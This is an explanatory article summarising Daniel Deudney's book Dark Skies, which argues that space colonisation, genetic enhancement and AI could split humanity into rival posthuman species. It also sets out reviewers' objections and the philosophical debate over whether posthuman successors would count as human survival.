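# Daniel Deudney's Dark Skies on transhumanism, AI and posthuman futures in space

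## Dark Skies and the movement it criticises

*Dark Skies: Space Expansionism, Planetary Geopolitics, and the Ends of Humanity* (2020) is a book by Daniel Deudney, a professor of political science and international relations at Johns Hopkins University. His earlier work dealt largely with nuclear weapons and world order. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he argued that nuclear weapons have made it too dangerous for states to go on without any common authority, and that they should accept binding mutual restraints rather than form a single world state. *Dark Skies* extends this concern to outer space.

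Supporters of space settlement often present it as insurance, since no single disaster could kill all humans if they lived on several worlds. Deudney argues the opposite, and Law & Liberty's *Should We Boldly Go?* quotes his thesis from the book: "Space colonization is likely to result in human extinction and should be avoided." Milligan (2024), in *Is Space Expansion the Road to Dystopia?*, quotes him as judging ambitious expansion undesirable "for at least several centuries". The planetary scientist Ian Crawford, in a 2022 review of *Dark Skies*, notes that Deudney also accepts that humanity must leave the Earth in the very long term to survive.

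Part of Deudney's case is historical. He counts intercontinental ballistic missiles as space weapons because they carry nuclear warheads through space on the way to their targets, and he concludes that the main effect of the space age so far has been to make nuclear war more likely. Several reviewers reject the classification. Al Globus of the National Space Society, in The Space Review's *Not so dark skies*, compares it to blaming the car industry for tank warfare. Bleddyn Bowen, a scholar of space warfare, remarks that nobody calls an arrow an air weapon because it flies through the air, and adds that states have other ways to deliver nuclear warheads. These objections weaken Deudney's historical argument much more than his forecast about altered humans and artificial intelligence (AI), which rests on what settlers might become and build.

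### Space expansionism and technological forecasting

Deudney calls the movement he criticises space expansionism. In a podcast interview excerpted in Literary Hub's *The Argument Against Human Colonies in Space*, he defines it as a roughly century-old body of thought which holds that humans can and should go into space and that what they do there will greatly benefit humanity. He places it within technological futurism, the larger and older attempt to forecast which technologies are possible and assess their consequences.

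Deudney's history of forecasting starts with Francis Bacon, the seventeenth-century English statesman and philosopher. Bacon gave an early account of the inductive method in science and expected the knowledge it produced to transform the human condition. His *New Atlantis*, which Deudney describes as an odd kind of science fiction, depicts a society full of advanced technologies and leaves readers to imagine what else might be possible. By the late nineteenth century the results of science were obvious, and H. G. Wells took up forecasting with more sophistication. In the twentieth century armed forces, corporations and government agencies made it routine. Deudney calls space expansionism "one module" within this enterprise.

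Deudney (2016) gives Wells a larger part in an earlier interview, *On Wells, World Government, and Our Possibly Dystopian Space Future*, and credits him with seeing past particular inventions to a general process of invention, deployment and diffusion. On this account, people who now try to work out what AI, space colonies or nanotechnology (building materials and machines from individual molecules) would mean for humans are following Wells. Deudney also calls space expansionism a "cosmic extension" of the project that Bacon began, which is why a book about space contains so much about technologies that people are developing on Earth.

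He also insists on separating the question of whether humans can settle space from whether they should. Enthusiasts treat every fall in the cost of reaching orbit as progress, but Deudney compares it to a fall in the cost of enriching uranium, which is progress only for someone who wants what enriched uranium makes possible. He doesn't think science needs settlers either. He said on the podcast that keeping a person alive in space costs about as much as it did fifty years ago, while robotic probes have become cheaper and more capable, mostly because of general advances in electronics.

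### Why enhancement and AI belong to the argument

Transhumanism is the view that humans may and should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. A posthuman is a descendant or creation of humans that has been altered so much that it no longer counts as human.

Deudney treats these ideas together with space settlement mainly because the technologies overlap. Space is extremely hostile to the human body. According to the journal The New Atlantis, he devotes a chapter to the technologies that expansionists say they will need to cope with it, from genetic engineering to deliberately altering whole planets, and to the disasters these could cause. In a 2020 review of *Dark Skies*, the engineer Kenneth Roy picks out four that worry Deudney: genetic modification, the merging of bodies and minds with machines, nanotechnology and AI. Bayesian Investor's *Dark Skies* (2023), a blog review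 by a self-described adversary, quotes Deudney's statement that the technologies that make expansion possible also pose many threats to human existence.

The advocates overlap as well. Elon Musk, who founded SpaceX to settle Mars, also co-founded OpenAI and Neuralink, which makes brain implants. According to a reviewer in *Boston Review*, most enthusiasts for space, artificial superintelligence (an AI that far exceeds humans across nearly all intellectual tasks), nanotechnology and genetic enhancement assume that humanity's successors will be better than humans. The extent of this overlap is hard to judge because Deudney describes the group loosely. A reviewer of *Dark Skies* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly* complains that he never concretely defines who the space expansionists are.

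Roy argues that having the same enthusiasts does not make space settlement and the four technologies a single project. He grants that all four are dangerous and would be useful in space, but he denies that settlement requires any of them. A colony of unaltered humans with ordinary computers is at least conceivable. If Roy is right, someone could support settlement and oppose enhancement without contradiction. Deudney can concede that and keep most of his argument, because he is predicting what settlers would do far from Earth, where an altered body would be an advantage and nobody could easily forbid it. His prediction would hold even if only some settlements adopted enhancement.

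### Three programmes for space

Deudney does not treat all plans for space alike. He sorts them into three programmes and attaches the names of well-known advocates to each.

The von Braun programme is military. Wernher von Braun built rockets for Nazi Germany and then the United States. Deudney, quoted in Boston Review, describes him as one of the first to propose dominating the whole planet from nuclear-armed platforms in orbit. The New Atlantis reports that programmes of this type have mostly guided what governments have done in space.

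Deudney names the programme of space settlement after Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian rocket pioneer who called the Earth the cradle of humanity. He also calls it habitat expansionism. It includes orbiting habitats, colonies on planets and asteroids, mining, and the re-engineering of planets. The New Atlantis also lists the creation of a version of humanity suited to space, whether by evolution or by engineering. Deudney therefore finds transhumanism among the programme's own stated aims.

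The Clarke–Sagan programme is named after the writer Arthur C. Clarke and the astronomer Carl Sagan. Its supporters want to use space to benefit the Earth by monitoring arms agreements and the environment, guarding against asteroids, and doing science. Crawford adds what Deudney calls Whole Earth Identity, the hope that pictures of the Earth from space will help people think of themselves as one community. Deudney's own preferences are close to this programme.

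Some reviewers find Deudney's categories too neat. Crawford doubts that such different people fit into them. The Boston Review piece describes only two paradigms, merging von Braun's and Tsiolkovsky's, and presents the boundary between the merged paradigm and Clarke–Sagan as fuzzier than Deudney allows. Clarke and Sagan were enthusiasts for space exploration, and the Sagan remark quoted in the review postpones settlement ("not yet") without ruling it out. The labels work better for plans than for people. A person can hold parts of all three programmes, but a plan to engineer new kinds of human for Mars clearly belongs to Tsiolkovsky's and not to the Clarke–Sagan programme of Earth observation and arms control.

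### From Promethean to Luddite

Besides the three space programmes, Deudney places attitudes to technology in general on a scale, which Boston Review describes. Promethean Technophilia is at one end, named after the Titan who stole fire from the gods for humans. Roy sums up the Promethean hope as a total transformation of the human condition, with material abundance and perhaps individual immortality. Luddite Technophobia is at the other end, named after the English workers who smashed textile machines. Deudney puts his own position, Cautious Soterianism, between the two and names it after Soteria, the Greek goddess of safety. A Cautious Soterian wants to slow technology down, steer it, regulate it and give up selected parts of it.

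Clive Hamilton had already set Prometheans against Soterians in *Earthmasters* (2013), a book about engineering the climate. Earth Island Journal's *The New Sorcerer's Apprentices* includes his account of a titanic struggle between the two camps. Deudney's scale also includes Luddites, at the far end, which puts Soterians in the middle.

How moderate that middle position is depends on the technology. Boston Review stresses that Deudney is no Luddite, and he does want more satellites, more robotic science and a shared defence against asteroids. The Bayesian Investor reviewer thinks Deudney is writing for people who find it obvious that technological progress should slow drastically or go backwards, and quotes the book's description of unlimited growth, the Promethean goal, as "the ideology of a cancer cell". The two reviewers focus on different parts of Deudney's position, which is permissive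 about technology that serves the Earth but comes close to prohibiting space settlement for several hundred years.

### The six dangers

Deudney makes his formal case late in the book, after presenting a theory of geopolitics, which describes how geography and technology together limit what political groups can do. From this theory he derives twelve propositions, by Globus's count, and applies them to a future in which humans live throughout the solar system. The result is a table of six dangers in the tenth chapter. The ratings below are those Globus reports. In this report, an "existential" danger is one that could end humanity or permanently and drastically reduce its prospects, though what counts as the end of humanity is disputed.

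| Deudney's term | In plain words | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Malefic geopolitics | Separate worlds, and in time separate species, tend towards war with each other | Catastrophic |
| Natural threat amplification | People who can push asteroids away from the Earth can also aim them at it | Catastrophic |
| Restraint reversal | Rivalry in space weakens treaties and other limits on dangerous technology | Serious |
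| Hierarchy enablement | Threats from space push the Earth towards a totalitarian world government | Serious |
| Alien generation | Human settlers give rise to new intelligent species | Existential |
| Monster multiplication | As more groups develop more technologies, dangers grow that nobody knows about or could know about | Existential |

Most of the argument about enhancement falls under alien generation. Settlers could diverge from other humans through slow evolution, but Globus's summary also lists genetic engineering, nanotechnology implants, machine parts and superintelligence as possible causes. AI also appears under restraint reversal, because governments might want to limit technologies such as superintelligence, nanotechnology and biotechnology by treaty, and might fail once rival powers exist beyond the Earth. Monster multiplication covers whatever else the settlers' laboratories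 produce. Malefic geopolitics is less central to the argument and concerns the wars that could make differences between species deadly.

*Dark Skies* rates only two dangers as existential, alien generation and monster multiplication, but many readers emphasise others. Milligan lists Deudney's four big worries as nuclear war, an authoritarian global state, asteroids used as weapons, and a war between Mars and the Earth, and does not include new species. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, also takes nuclear weapons and the steering of asteroids to be the book's great risks, and notes that Deudney mentions advanced AI but doesn't spend much time on it. If the ratings reflect Deudney's considered view, his claim about extinction depends heavily on the part of the argument that these readers treat as secondary.

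The difference affects what a critic has to refute. Globus argues at length that asteroids make poor weapons because they are hard to aim, slow to arrive and easy to track, and nuclear warheads work better. He concludes that this also undermines the predictions about war, treaties and totalitarian government, all of which assume a threat to the Earth from space. He does not extend the conclusion to alien generation or monster multiplication, and it would not follow, because a hostile new species could attack by other means.

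Globus accepts the premise of monster multiplication, that more groups with more technologies would create more unknown dangers, but replies that people could have said the same when they began to chip flint arrowheads. A warning that applies to every invention cannot by itself show that settling space is worse than the alternatives. Globus also complains that Deudney quantifies nothing and never compares the six dangers with those of a future without settlements. The ratings describe how bad each outcome would be but not how probable it is, which the claim "likely to result in human extinction" requires.

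### "The ends of humanity"

The last words of the subtitle, "the Ends of Humanity", also appear in the title of the tenth chapter, "Solar space, island Earth & the ends of humanity". In 2016, when Deudney was still working on the book, the subtitle had the singular "the End of Humanity", which most readers would take to mean extinction. The plural can also mean purposes. On this reading, Deudney is writing about both how humanity might cease to exist and what humanity is for. But the plural may simply refer to the several ways humanity could end, since the chapter describes several dangers.

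The double meaning is an inference from the wording, but it fits the dispute. In the 2016 interview, Deudney describes the expansionists' goal as a solar system with many intelligent species, all equipped with very advanced technology. He says they celebrate this as a great leap in the evolution of life, but that it could well bring about the end of humanity. Someone who believes that humans exist to spread life and intelligence could fully accept his forecast and still welcome the outcome, because in their view humanity would have served its purpose by giving way to something else.

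## How life in space could divide humanity into rival species

As Roy explains it, Deudney's term "alien generation" refers to humans creating aliens. Taken together, the reviewers' accounts of the book present his forecast as a chain of steps, each making the next more likely.

| Step | Kind | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Settlers live where unaltered bodies fare badly | Biological | Habitats cannot reproduce conditions on Earth well enough |
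| Selection, genetic engineering and implants fit settlers to their surroundings | Biological and technological | Changing the body is easier than changing the habitat |
| Distance keeps the groups apart | Technological | Travel stays slow and expensive |
| Bodies, cultures and loyalties diverge | Biological and political | Contact is too weak to hold the groups together |
| No common authority restrains the groups | Political | Federation fails or nobody attempts it |
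| The stronger may destroy the weaker, including the humans on Earth | Political and technological | Somebody has both a motive and a sufficient weapon |

For six steps in a row to be more likely than not, each needs a probability of about 89 per cent on average, given the ones before it. But having many settlements would raise the danger, because the process could stall in most of them and still finish in one.

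### From settlers to new species

Weak gravity, radiation and life in sealed habitats would make most places beyond the Earth hard on human bodies. Gravity on Mars, for example, is a little over a third of the Earth's. According to *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, Deudney expects that people would have to adapt both biologically and technologically to survive in such places.

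Natural selection could turn settlers in space into a separate species. Those whose genes happened to suit low gravity or high radiation would have more surviving children. With few newcomers to mix with, their population would diverge from the one on Earth until the two could no longer interbreed. Boston Review compares this to the Galápagos Islands, where isolated populations of animals became separate species. Technology could divide humanity much faster, because settlers could edit their children's genes or replace parts of their own bodies with machines.

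Some settlers could adapt their habitat instead of their bodies. An O'Neill cylinder, a large space habitat, rotates to create artificial gravity, and Roy notes that builders could shield space settlements heavily against radiation. People living there would have less reason to alter themselves than people on Mars, where settlers can't increase the gravity.

Globus objects that speciation takes a long time and that forecasts that far ahead are unreliable. Human prehistory supports him, since Neanderthals and modern humans could still have children together after several hundred thousand years of mostly separate evolution. Natural selection is very unlikely to produce a new human species in the several centuries for which Deudney wants to postpone settlement, so over that period Deudney's forecast depends on engineering. Roy criticizes much of the book but accepts this forecast. He thinks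 genetic engineering and machine enhancement could make divergence fairly quick. Even if the Earth and most settlements agreed to forgo both, he adds, one isolated settlement could produce something alien and perhaps hostile to humans.

Globus replies that engineered humans would probably appear first on Earth, well before anyone settles space on a large scale. He also thinks they would be more dangerous on Earth, where they could attack suddenly. A force from the Kuiper Belt, the region of icy bodies beyond Neptune, might take years to arrive and would be visible on the way. If he is right, a ban on settlement would leave much of the danger in place.

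Living in space would separate altered people from the rest of humanity. On Earth they would share governments, markets and families with everyone else, and regulators could reach the laboratories. Globus concedes that secrecy would be harder on Earth, and that a civilisation with many settlements could create a dangerous new species much more easily by hiding the work in one or a few of them. He also sees isolation as a safety feature, because a remote laboratory could be destroyed if an experiment went out of control. That works only if the people able to destroy it know about the experiment and want to stop it.

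### Distance and the Earth's position

Deudney thinks the Earth would be badly placed in a conflict with its former colonies because it has a deep gravity well, meaning that rockets need a great deal of energy to climb away from it. To escape for good, an object needs a speed of 11.2 kilometres per second at the Earth's surface but only 5.0 on Mars. The energy per kilogram is half the square of the speed:

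- Earth: ½ × (11,200 m/s)² ≈ 62.7 million joules
- Mars: ½ × (5,000 m/s)² = 12.5 million joules

Leaving the Earth takes about five times as much energy per kilogram as leaving Mars. The gap is wider for rockets, because they must also lift their fuel. An ideal rocket with an exhaust speed of 4.5 kilometres per second, roughly that of hydrogen engines, needs a launch mass 12 times its final mass to reach the Earth's escape speed, but only 3 times to reach that of Mars.

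An object that falls to Earth from far away reaches at least 11.2 kilometres per second before the air slows it, so each kilogram carries at least as much energy as 15 kilograms of TNT. For an object falling to Mars, the equivalent is 3 kilograms of TNT.

These figures show that the Earth would need more resources per kilogram to fight a war from its surface, but not that it would lose such a war or that anyone would start one. Weapons already in orbit or on the Moon would have made much of the climb before the war began. The Earth would also have far more people and factories than a young colony, and could sustain the extra effort for a long time.

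The distance between Earth and Mars varies from 54.6 to 401 million kilometres. A radio signal takes about 3 minutes to cross it at the closest and 22 at the farthest, and a reply takes just as long. Nobody could hold an ordinary conversation, but news, laws and orders would arrive within the hour. Crawford uses this to argue against Deudney, who elsewhere in the book measures "effective distance" by how long communication takes. Crawford points out that, by this measure, the whole solar system is now far smaller than the thirteen American states were in 1787.

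People travel much more slowly than messages, though. Inspectors, police and future spouses would all need months to reach Mars. The solar system's worlds could share a parliament that debates in writing, but the distances would still limit intermarriage and delay enforcement, both of which alien generation requires. Globus complains more generally that *Dark Skies* makes no attempt to show how a theory developed for a fixed globe, where France and Germany always share a border, should change for worlds that constantly move relative to each other.

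### Government among the settlements

Deudney doubts that space settlers would live under one law, though groups that live far apart can. He describes their situation as anarchy in the international relations sense, which Law & Liberty explains as the lack of a higher authority that can reliably resolve disputes and enforce the outcome, rather than disorder. He compares it with the failed attempts in the late nineteenth century to join Britain and its settler colonies in an imperial federation.

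Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, finds that comparison reassuring. The federation never came about, yet Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand have lived at peace with one another. He counts roughly 11 years of war between Britain and its settler colonies, including the future United States, in the four centuries since about 1600, or just under 3 per cent of the time.

The count shows that people can settle distant lands, and even break away, without frequent fighting, but it is weaker evidence about rival species. The colonists and the British at home shared a language and many relatives, and migrants kept crossing between them. Relations between colonists and the peoples already living in those lands were far worse. McCluskey sets those peoples aside because space has no equivalent, which is true at the start of settlement. If alien generation happened, space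 would later contain groups at least as foreign to each other as the colonists and those peoples were.

Crawford thinks federation could succeed if it started early. A federal world government might develop over the next century or so, as settlement began, and each colony could then belong to it from the start. He points to Hawaii, which is a full member of the United States despite lying in the middle of the Pacific. His proposal challenges the political part of Deudney's argument, since differences between altered humans would matter much less if they all answered to the same courts. But it requires Earth's states to unite first, which he accepts looks utopian at present.

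Despotism would make a union harder, because rulers who tolerate no checks at home are unlikely to accept them from outside. Deudney expects despotism both in the settlements and on Earth, for different reasons. In a settlement, as Bowen explains, a few people would control the air, water, light and food, and the residents could not live anywhere else nearby. Deudney compares settlements to ships, which he says "are never governed as democracies". McCluskey answers that eighteenth-century pirate ships were governed democratically. But pirates could leave at the next port, and Bowen takes the danger of tyranny in space seriously because settlers would have nowhere else to go.

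On Earth, the pressure would come from enemies in space. A world government with no rivals would have nobody to arm against, but once humans live throughout the solar system, Earth's government "becomes one of many world governments", in a passage Crawford quotes. Deudney calls a threat from space "a sure path to the political unification of the Earth" and expects a government formed under such a threat to concentrate power.

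Globus doubts that threats have this effect. He argues that the Soviet Union, Nazi Germany and other totalitarian states did not face significantly more danger than Britain, France or Switzerland, and that North and South Korea developed in opposite directions in very similar circumstances. Crawford adds that a world government would need considerable central power to deal with the Earth's own problems, so the risk of tyranny would exist even without colonies. Both objections concern the forecast for the Earth and do not address the argument about sealed habitats, where power comes from control of the life support.

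### Why separate species might fight

In Boston Review's account of the conflict, species that spread and diversify compete for space and resources, and intelligent ones also compete for prestige. Globus replies that energy and materials in space are so abundant that wars over them would tend to become obsolete, and that people in fragile habitats have good reason to avoid provocation. In his summary of Deudney's argument, Earth might still attract invaders because it suits life better than any other world. But settlers would have less use for Earth as they adapted to living elsewhere.

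Fear could start a war even between groups that wanted nothing from each other. The philosopher Émile Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, made this the main argument of a 2018 article in the journal *Futures*, inspired by Deudney's then unpublished book. Torres summarised the article for a general audience in *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (Nautilus, 2018).

Torres also begins with divergence, and expects technology to change bodies and minds much more than natural selection does. Cultures, languages and religions would diverge too. Species would struggle to read each other's intentions, and some might doubt that others were conscious and so feel no duty to spare them. Uncertainty about intentions leads to what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma. When one group arms itself purely for defence, its neighbour cannot be sure of the motive and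 arms in response, which the first group then takes as evidence of hostile plans. This spiral can end in war even when everyone involved is peaceful.

Torres argues that humanity's two familiar ways of keeping the peace would not work across interstellar space. The first is a government strong enough to enforce it, which the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes called the Leviathan. A call for help from the planet candidate Gliese 581 d, about 20 light years away, would take 20 years to reach the Earth, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light would take another 80 to get there. The second is deterrence, the threat to retaliate against any attacker. With perhaps billions of species, victims might not know whom to retaliate against, and a first strike with a sufficiently powerful weapon might leave no one to retaliate. The article concludes that, for space colonisation,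 "the longer the delay, the better", as quoted by the philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018).

The astronomer Milan Ćirković answered in the same journal with *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* (Ćirković, 2018), which argues that aggression, territoriality and favouritism towards kin are products of natural selection. Beings who design their successors, or copy their minds between computers, would no longer be subject to natural selection, and he sees no reason to expect them to keep these traits. This is a careful version of what Deudney calls the ascensionist assumption, the belief that humanity's successors will be significantly better than humans. It also misses much of Torres's argument, because the security dilemma affects peaceful beings too. Ćirković allows that goals and ideologies could still clash, but he puts the burden of proof on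 anyone who thinks such clashes would often lead to war.

Ćirković's reply is stronger on practical matters. An army crossing interstellar space would face defenders with overwhelming advantages in supplies and knowledge of the territory, and plunderers could find billions of undefended stars elsewhere. Torres also imagined weapons that could destroy galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and more energy than converting the entire mass of 3,000 suns would release.

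Much of this does little to help Deudney, or Torres's critics elsewhere, because *Dark Skies* is mainly about the solar system, where distances are far shorter. Ćirković calls delays of minutes or hours there trivial and says nothing supports the idea that a Mars colony is more likely than life on Earth to lead to new species and deadly conflict. In *The nutshell kings*, Ćirković (2022) grants that weapons much smaller than galaxy-destroyers could play a part in an interplanetary war, but considers it hypocritical to worry about distant wars when existing weapons already threaten the only planet humans inhabit.

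His moral objection applies to both writers. If technology will diversify humans on Earth anyway, and diversity leads to war, then the same reasoning supports suppressing diversity on Earth. He finds that conclusion repugnant, and blames history's worst atrocities on attempts to impose uniformity. Deudney could answer that diversity is dangerous only without a common government. Deudney's argument would then depend mostly on its political steps, and much less on differences between bodies. McCluskey doubts that such differences matter much. He observes that humans get along well with cats, while nearly identical political factions fight bitterly.

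### Whether a war could end humanity

Deflecting an asteroid away from the Earth is easier than aiming one at it, which is the misuse Deudney fears. The Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so a defender only has to make an asteroid arrive a few minutes early or late. An attacker has to predict its path precisely, often years ahead, and Globus adds that a suitable large asteroid might not come near a chosen target for centuries. He concedes that a mature mining industry that routinely moved asteroids would someday make aiming practical, and that a spy inside the organisation tracking them might hide a changed orbit.

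Crawford nevertheless agrees with Deudney about how the danger compares with natural impacts. He thinks that if nobody governs space, a deliberate strike with a large asteroid is almost certainly more probable in the next few centuries than a natural impact that destroys civilisation. This is a weak claim, because such natural impacts are so rare. Ćirković gives the traditional estimate for one that wipes out humanity as one in 100 million per year, or 3 in a million over three centuries, although smaller impacts that could still ruin civilisation are more common. Milligan expects the danger to pass, since the technology for attack is much the same as the technology for defence. He sees the Cold War as a parallel to the period before defences catch up, because its highest risk was also concentrated in a fairly short time.

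A biological weapon that killed all humans would also kill its users, and Deudney argues that "this limiting factor disappears if adversaries have biologically diverged". McCluskey replies that smallpox devastated the Americas even though its victims and those who brought it were the same species, and that the outcome depends more on how fast people develop defences. Ćirković, answering a similar claim by Torres, notes that few germs attack only one species. An attacker would therefore need a specially designed germ, or a body so altered, perhaps mostly machine, that ordinary germs could not harm it.

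Law & Liberty quotes Deudney's description of a settled solar system as "extremely offense dominant", meaning that attacking is much easier than defending. The futures researcher Anders Sandberg argues nearly the opposite in the interview *Anders Sandberg on war in space, whether civilizations age*. He says spreading out makes people safer, because a missile fired at someone near Mars takes months to arrive and the target can move in the meantime. He makes an exception for orbits around the Earth, where everything is close together and moving fast. The advantage he describes applies to ships and movable habitats, but most of the humans in Deudney's forecast live on a planet, which cannot move out of the way. They would still have months to intercept whatever was coming.

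The Effective Altruism Forum post points out that the victors of even a terrible war would presumably survive, so humanity would end only if the victors were not human. Bowen considers Deudney's overall argument logically sound but too pessimistic about extinction, because humans can already destroy themselves and living in space would not change that.

Milligan doubts the whole forecast. He thinks political change could go either way and other technologies will interfere, and he does not believe anyone can know where such a complex process is heading. He admits that this uncertainty does not settle what to do, since someone who prioritizes avoiding the worst outcome might follow Deudney's advice without sharing his confidence.

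The New Atlantis notes that Deudney gives no date for the conflict. English colonists in America took about 150 years to rebel, and the reviewer suggests doubling or tripling that for Mars because building a colony there is so much harder. That would put a war 300 to 450 years after the first settlement, leaving a long time to prepare.

Deudney explained in comments on a draft of Crawford's review in April 2022 that he did not mean humanity should give up settlement for ever. He wants people to bring nuclear weapons under effective control and stop damaging the Earth's life support before they expand into space.

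## Whether posthuman successors would count as human survival

Posthumans could end humanity by killing every human or by replacing humanity without killing anyone. Settlers could change over many generations while the people on Earth also changed, or had fewer and fewer children, until no humans were left. Deudney seems to count this as extinction too. He rates the emergence of new species as existential and war between worlds as only catastrophic. In a sentence Milligan quotes from the book, Deudney also lists "the eventual extinction of humanity" separately from war and oppression.

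### Evolution's next step

According to Boston Review, advocates of expansion appeal to evolution more often than to security or freedom. In a promotional video for SpaceX, Elon Musk argues that life began as single cells, moved from the oceans onto land, grew into many-celled forms and became conscious, so the next step is to make it "multiplanetary". His reason for taking this step is that anything "important enough to fit on the scale of evolution" is important. The reviewer is unsure whether that is a tautology or a non sequitur. Either way, a trend in the history of life does not show that anyone ought to continue it.

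Deudney's own objection is more specific. It can be set out in four steps, the first two of which he attributes to the expansionists in his 2016 interview:

1. Expansionists want intelligent life to spread through the solar system.
2. They expect the beings who spread to diverge from humans.
3. Beings that diverge far enough are no longer human.
4. A plan for the survival of life is therefore not a plan for the survival of humanity.

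In a passage quoted by Boston Review, Deudney concludes that space expansion may be "an agenda of survival for life" but is "an expensive suicide cult" for humanity. He says pursuing it would make humans "uniquely stupidly suicidal" among all the species that have ever lived.

Deudney's four steps do not quite show that settling space would be suicide for humanity. Settlers who became posthuman on Mars would leave billions of humans on Earth, so something else would have to remove those humans. A war could do so, but then the objection is again about killing. People on Earth could also alter themselves. Roy expects them to do so whatever happens in space, because the advantages are too great to pass up, and in that case space settlement would not be to blame.

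The claim that space settlement insures humanity against extinction is weaker if the settlers become posthuman. If a disaster killed everyone on Earth, posthumans on Mars would keep intelligence going, but humanity would still be extinct. Someone who wants colonies as a backup for humanity therefore has a reason to keep the colonists human, and can't consistently celebrate their becoming something else.

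Advocates who openly want to spread life rather than humanity avoid this inconsistency. In *Posthumans in Space*, the astrophysicist Janna Levin describes a *New York Times* interview in which the investor Peter Thiel was asked whether humanity should endure. He paused for a very long time, then said that it should, but not necessarily in its present form. Levin adds that some people in AI think human extinction would deserve no more mourning than that of the Neanderthals, though she presumes that the vast majority want to benefit humanity.

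Wanting humans to become something else is also different from wanting them gone. Ćirković (2026), in *The penalty of Adams*, calls the pairing of transhumanism with antihumanism a "false symmetry". If humanity changed gradually, every generation could live out its natural life, and nobody would commit anything like suicide. A kind of being would disappear, and Deudney needs a reason to think this would be a terrible loss even if no individual suffered from it.

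### Whether successors would be better

Many expansionists would say that nothing would be lost, because they assume that the successors would be an improvement (the ascensionist assumption). If posthumans were morally better than humans, they would be unlikely to attack the Earth, and even the complete replacement of humans might be a change for the better.

Evolution gives no reason to expect species to become more tolerant of one another. The reviewer in Boston Review points out that 3.5 billion years of evolution have not noticeably had that effect. Natural selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and kindness only sometimes does. The reviewer accuses expansionists of appealing to evolution to justify spreading life while tacitly expecting its competitive side to disappear.

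Nick Bostrom, a philosopher much friendlier to transhumanism than Deudney, lends him some support. In *The future of human evolution*, Bostrom (2004) describes futures in which unguided evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent forms of organisation but gradually eliminates every kind of being we care about. He argues that under certain conditions the only remedy might be a globally coordinated policy that changes which traits help future beings to multiply. Such a policy would need an authority that every settlement obeyed, and Deudney thinks distance would prevent this.

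None of this shows that successors would be worse than humans. As Ćirković argued against Torres, people who design their descendants need not leave the result to natural selection. They could try to make them more patient and generous, but they could also make them obedient or warlike. Whether the ascensionist assumption holds therefore depends on who designs the successors and what those designers want, and we can learn very little about either from the history of life.

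### A trillion posthumans

Suppose the assumption is true. In a thousand years no humans remain, but there are a trillion posthumans, all descended from people alive today. They live long, free and happy lives throughout the solar system, and nobody killed anyone to bring this about.

Humanity has come to an end by Deudney's standard, but no existential catastrophe has occurred under the definition of existential risk that Bostrom introduced in *Existential Risks* in 2002. That definition covers outcomes that would either annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The trillion posthumans are intelligent, their ancestors came from Earth, and their future looks excellent.

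Bostrom would nevertheless agree that the human species is extinct. In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), he says humans could go extinct either by dying out or by turning into something too different to count as *Homo sapiens*. He also distinguishes extinction risk from existential risk. He and Deudney could therefore agree on everything that happens over the thousand years, and even call it extinction, but still disagree about whether it was a disaster.

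The two standards differ more clearly on other outcomes. The table applies each standard to cases that standard's author may not have had in mind.

| Outcome | Does humanity survive, by Deudney's standard? | Is it an existential catastrophe, by Bostrom's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans die out and nothing intelligent follows them | No | Yes |
| Posthumans replace humans peacefully and live well | No | No |
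| Posthumans kill all humans and then live well | No | Probably not |
| Intelligent machines without consciousness replace humans | No | Yes, if their future contains nothing desirable |
| Humans live well on the Earth and never leave it | Yes | Possibly, because they give up a much larger future |
| Humans live well on the Earth and posthumans live well in space | Yes | No |

The third row is awkward for Bostrom, because a definition of catastrophe that leaves out the murder of every human seems incomplete. He could answer that the killing would be monstrous for other reasons, and that his definition concerns only the long-term potential of intelligent life.

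The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, discusses a similar case, in which another species takes over. If that species had the intelligence and sentience that made humans special, the loss of humans might not be the kind of loss the definition should capture. This suggests replacing "human species" in the definition with "intelligent and sentient life". Since sentience is the capacity to have experiences, the unconscious machines would not count as survivors. Greaves also would not require survivors to live on Earth, since physical location has no moral importance in itself.

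### The value of a large future

Cody Fenwick, in *Summary of and thoughts on Dark Skies by Daniel Deudney*, calls the comparison between altered descendants and extinction one of the weakest parts of the book's argument. Fenwick says Deudney gives almost no serious thought to the possibility that such descendants would have lives well worth living, in a future that people today might be happy to create. In the example above, a trillion good lives and an empty solar system count the same by Deudney's standard, since humanity is gone in both.

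Reviewing *Dark Skies* on Bayesian Investor, McCluskey sums up the dispute by saying that where Bostrom sees a future with 10<sup>32</sup> people, Deudney sees 10<sup>32</sup> aliens. If each of those lives is worth as much as a human life today, lowering the chance of losing them by one in a billion billion is worth 10<sup>14</sup> lives on average (10<sup>32</sup> × 10<sup>−18</sup>), over 12,000 times the number of people now alive, but the result is zero if alien lives have no value.

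A larger future population is better only if the lives are good. Torres, in Nautilus, reports Ćirković's estimate that settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around the Milky Way, could allow for 10<sup>46</sup> people per century, and asks whether their lives would be worthwhile. A future that large could contain misery on the same scale. Many philosophers also doubt that creating a happy person is good in the way that helping an existing one is, so they give such totals much less weight.

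Someone who accepts the totals could still support Deudney's policy. If civilisation in space could last a billion years and its value built up at a steady rate, waiting 300 years would lose 300 ÷ 1,000,000,000 of the total, or 3 parts in 10 million. The delay would be worthwhile if it improved the odds of a good future by more than about that proportion. On Bostrom's view of what matters, there is therefore little reason to hurry but a very strong reason to keep the delay from becoming permanent.

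### Life on Earth as the thing to save

In *Greening the Universe*, Andrea Owe (2022) defends space expansion on the basis of ecocentrism, the view that the Earth's whole living system has value in its own right and that humans are one part of it. Owe holds that expansion is about continuing the story of life that began on Earth, "not about one particular species in its current form", and expects that story to include posthumans and hybrids of biology and technology.

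Owe accepts Deudney's description of space expansion as a plan for the survival of life, but sees that as a reason to support it. The Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable, and only species that have left will survive. Only humans can arrange for any to leave. Owe considers it deeply anthropocentric to close off the future of all other life because of what a few generations of one species have done.

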